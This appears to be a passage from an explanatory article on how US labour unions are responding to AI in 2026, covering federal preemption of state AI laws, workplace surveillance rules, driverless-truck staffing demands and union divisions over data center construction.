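In March 2026 President Trump sent Congress a framework for regulating AI. Weykamp (2026) reports in *Punching In* that it called for online safeguards for children and faster permits for data centers, but left out protection against discrimination at work. The framework also asked Congress to protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorized AI copies. Actors and writers want that protection, but it would not help assembly workers.

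Unions objected most to the request that Congress overturn state AI regulations. Companies generally argue that one national standard is easier to follow than 50 different ones. But Congress can override state laws without replacing them, and Trump's framework leaves out workplace safety and discrimination, so workers could lose state protections without gaining federal ones.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal statute overriding those laws would have to pass both chambers, which became much less likely when Democrats won the midterms. A Democratic Congress could pass protections for workers but would probably not have the votes to overcome a veto. The states are therefore likely to write most of the new rules for the next two years.

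Bomey (2026) writes in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that the AFL-CIO has concentrated on the states, where it wants laws to stop employers from using AI to monitor workers. Shuler has also said that employers should not take workers' data without consent, or "fire us by app just because a machine told you to".

Rules like these would not save many jobs in car plants, because a company could obey all of them and still replace its assemblers. They could do more about Fain's other complaint, that AI turns people into "an adjunct to the tool". If cameras time each movement on the line, a limit on surveillance would keep software from setting the pace for the remaining workers.

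The Teamsters' demand for a human "safety operator" in every self-driving truck and robotaxi is more direct. The rule would protect jobs by requiring a person in each vehicle, whatever the technology can do. Chris Urmson, who runs the self-driving truck company Aurora, has called the union's campaign misguided because trucking is dangerous and bad for drivers' health.

The UAW would find it harder to justify the same kind of rule. A self-driving truck shares the road with the public, so a legislator can require a human driver on safety grounds. On an assembly line, the people at risk are mostly workers, and the company can argue that a plant is safest with fewer people near the machines. The cobot that malfunctioned at Factory ZERO gives the union a case for stricter rules on robots that work beside people, but such rules might encourage companies to remove the workers.

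### Why unions disagree

Unions were largely united against NAFTA but are divided over AI, partly because AI data centers are bringing some of their members a lot of work. An apprentice at one IBEW local in Columbus, Ohio, told Labor Notes that data centers now provide 60% of the local's work. Arthur Wheaton, who directs labor studies at a Cornell University center in Buffalo, told Bomey, "One loses, the other might gain."

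Some construction unions have gone beyond defending data center jobs and are working with the companies involved. North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of unions with more than 3 million members, signed agreements in 2026 with Meta, BlackRock and OpenAI that fund apprenticeships and increase union hiring on data center projects. Labor Notes reports that the companies get political help in return, and that union officers encourage members to attend local hearings in their work clothes. The IBEW and four other unions also joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in the American Infrastructure Alliance.

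The split is evident in Michigan, Fain's home state. In June, Governor Gretchen Whitmer and Sean McGarvey, the president of the building trades federation, attended the groundbreaking for a huge OpenAI and Oracle data center in Saline Township. Michigan Representative Rashida Tlaib, a cosponsor of the moratorium bill, called the project "disgusting".

Unions outside construction also disagree about the moratorium. National Nurses United and the American Association of University Professors have endorsed it. The professors' association belongs to Weingarten's federation, which does not support a moratorium. The federation has accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for a centre in New York that trains teachers to use AI. Weingarten says the training puts teachers in charge of the technology. Trevor Griffey, an officer of one of the federation's locals in California, told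 Truthout that the federation has put too much effort into helping teachers adapt and too little into organizing them.

In a resolution at its June convention, the AFL-CIO called for union labour on data centers, for tech companies to pay their share of energy and water costs, and for more protection from AI at work. Shuler opposes a moratorium but wants "guardrails". Sara Nelson of the flight attendants' union thought the resolution fell short, and wanted all the unions to meet and work out how AI was affecting each industry.

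Many construction workers also have doubts. Labor Notes interviewed members of nine locals that build data centers and heard complaints that conditions were bad and that workers had lost power on the job. One IBEW steward was working 58 hours a week on an Amazon site so crowded that people shouted at each other to move ladders. The Columbus apprentice said the sites had almost no fully qualified electricians to train people like her.

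In Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), Stephen Lerner calls for unions to join the opposition to data centers outright. Construction workers would bear nearly all of the resulting losses. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests a more practical course, in which construction unions demand job protection and a share of profits from AI companies. These unions have unusual leverage because the companies need both their skills and their political support.

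So far they have used it mainly for their own members, through apprenticeships and union hiring. An electricians' union could in principle refuse to campaign for OpenAI's data centers until the company backed a law on automation in factories. Its members would risk well-paid work to protect people in another union. Fain has not yet said publicly what he would ask them to demand.
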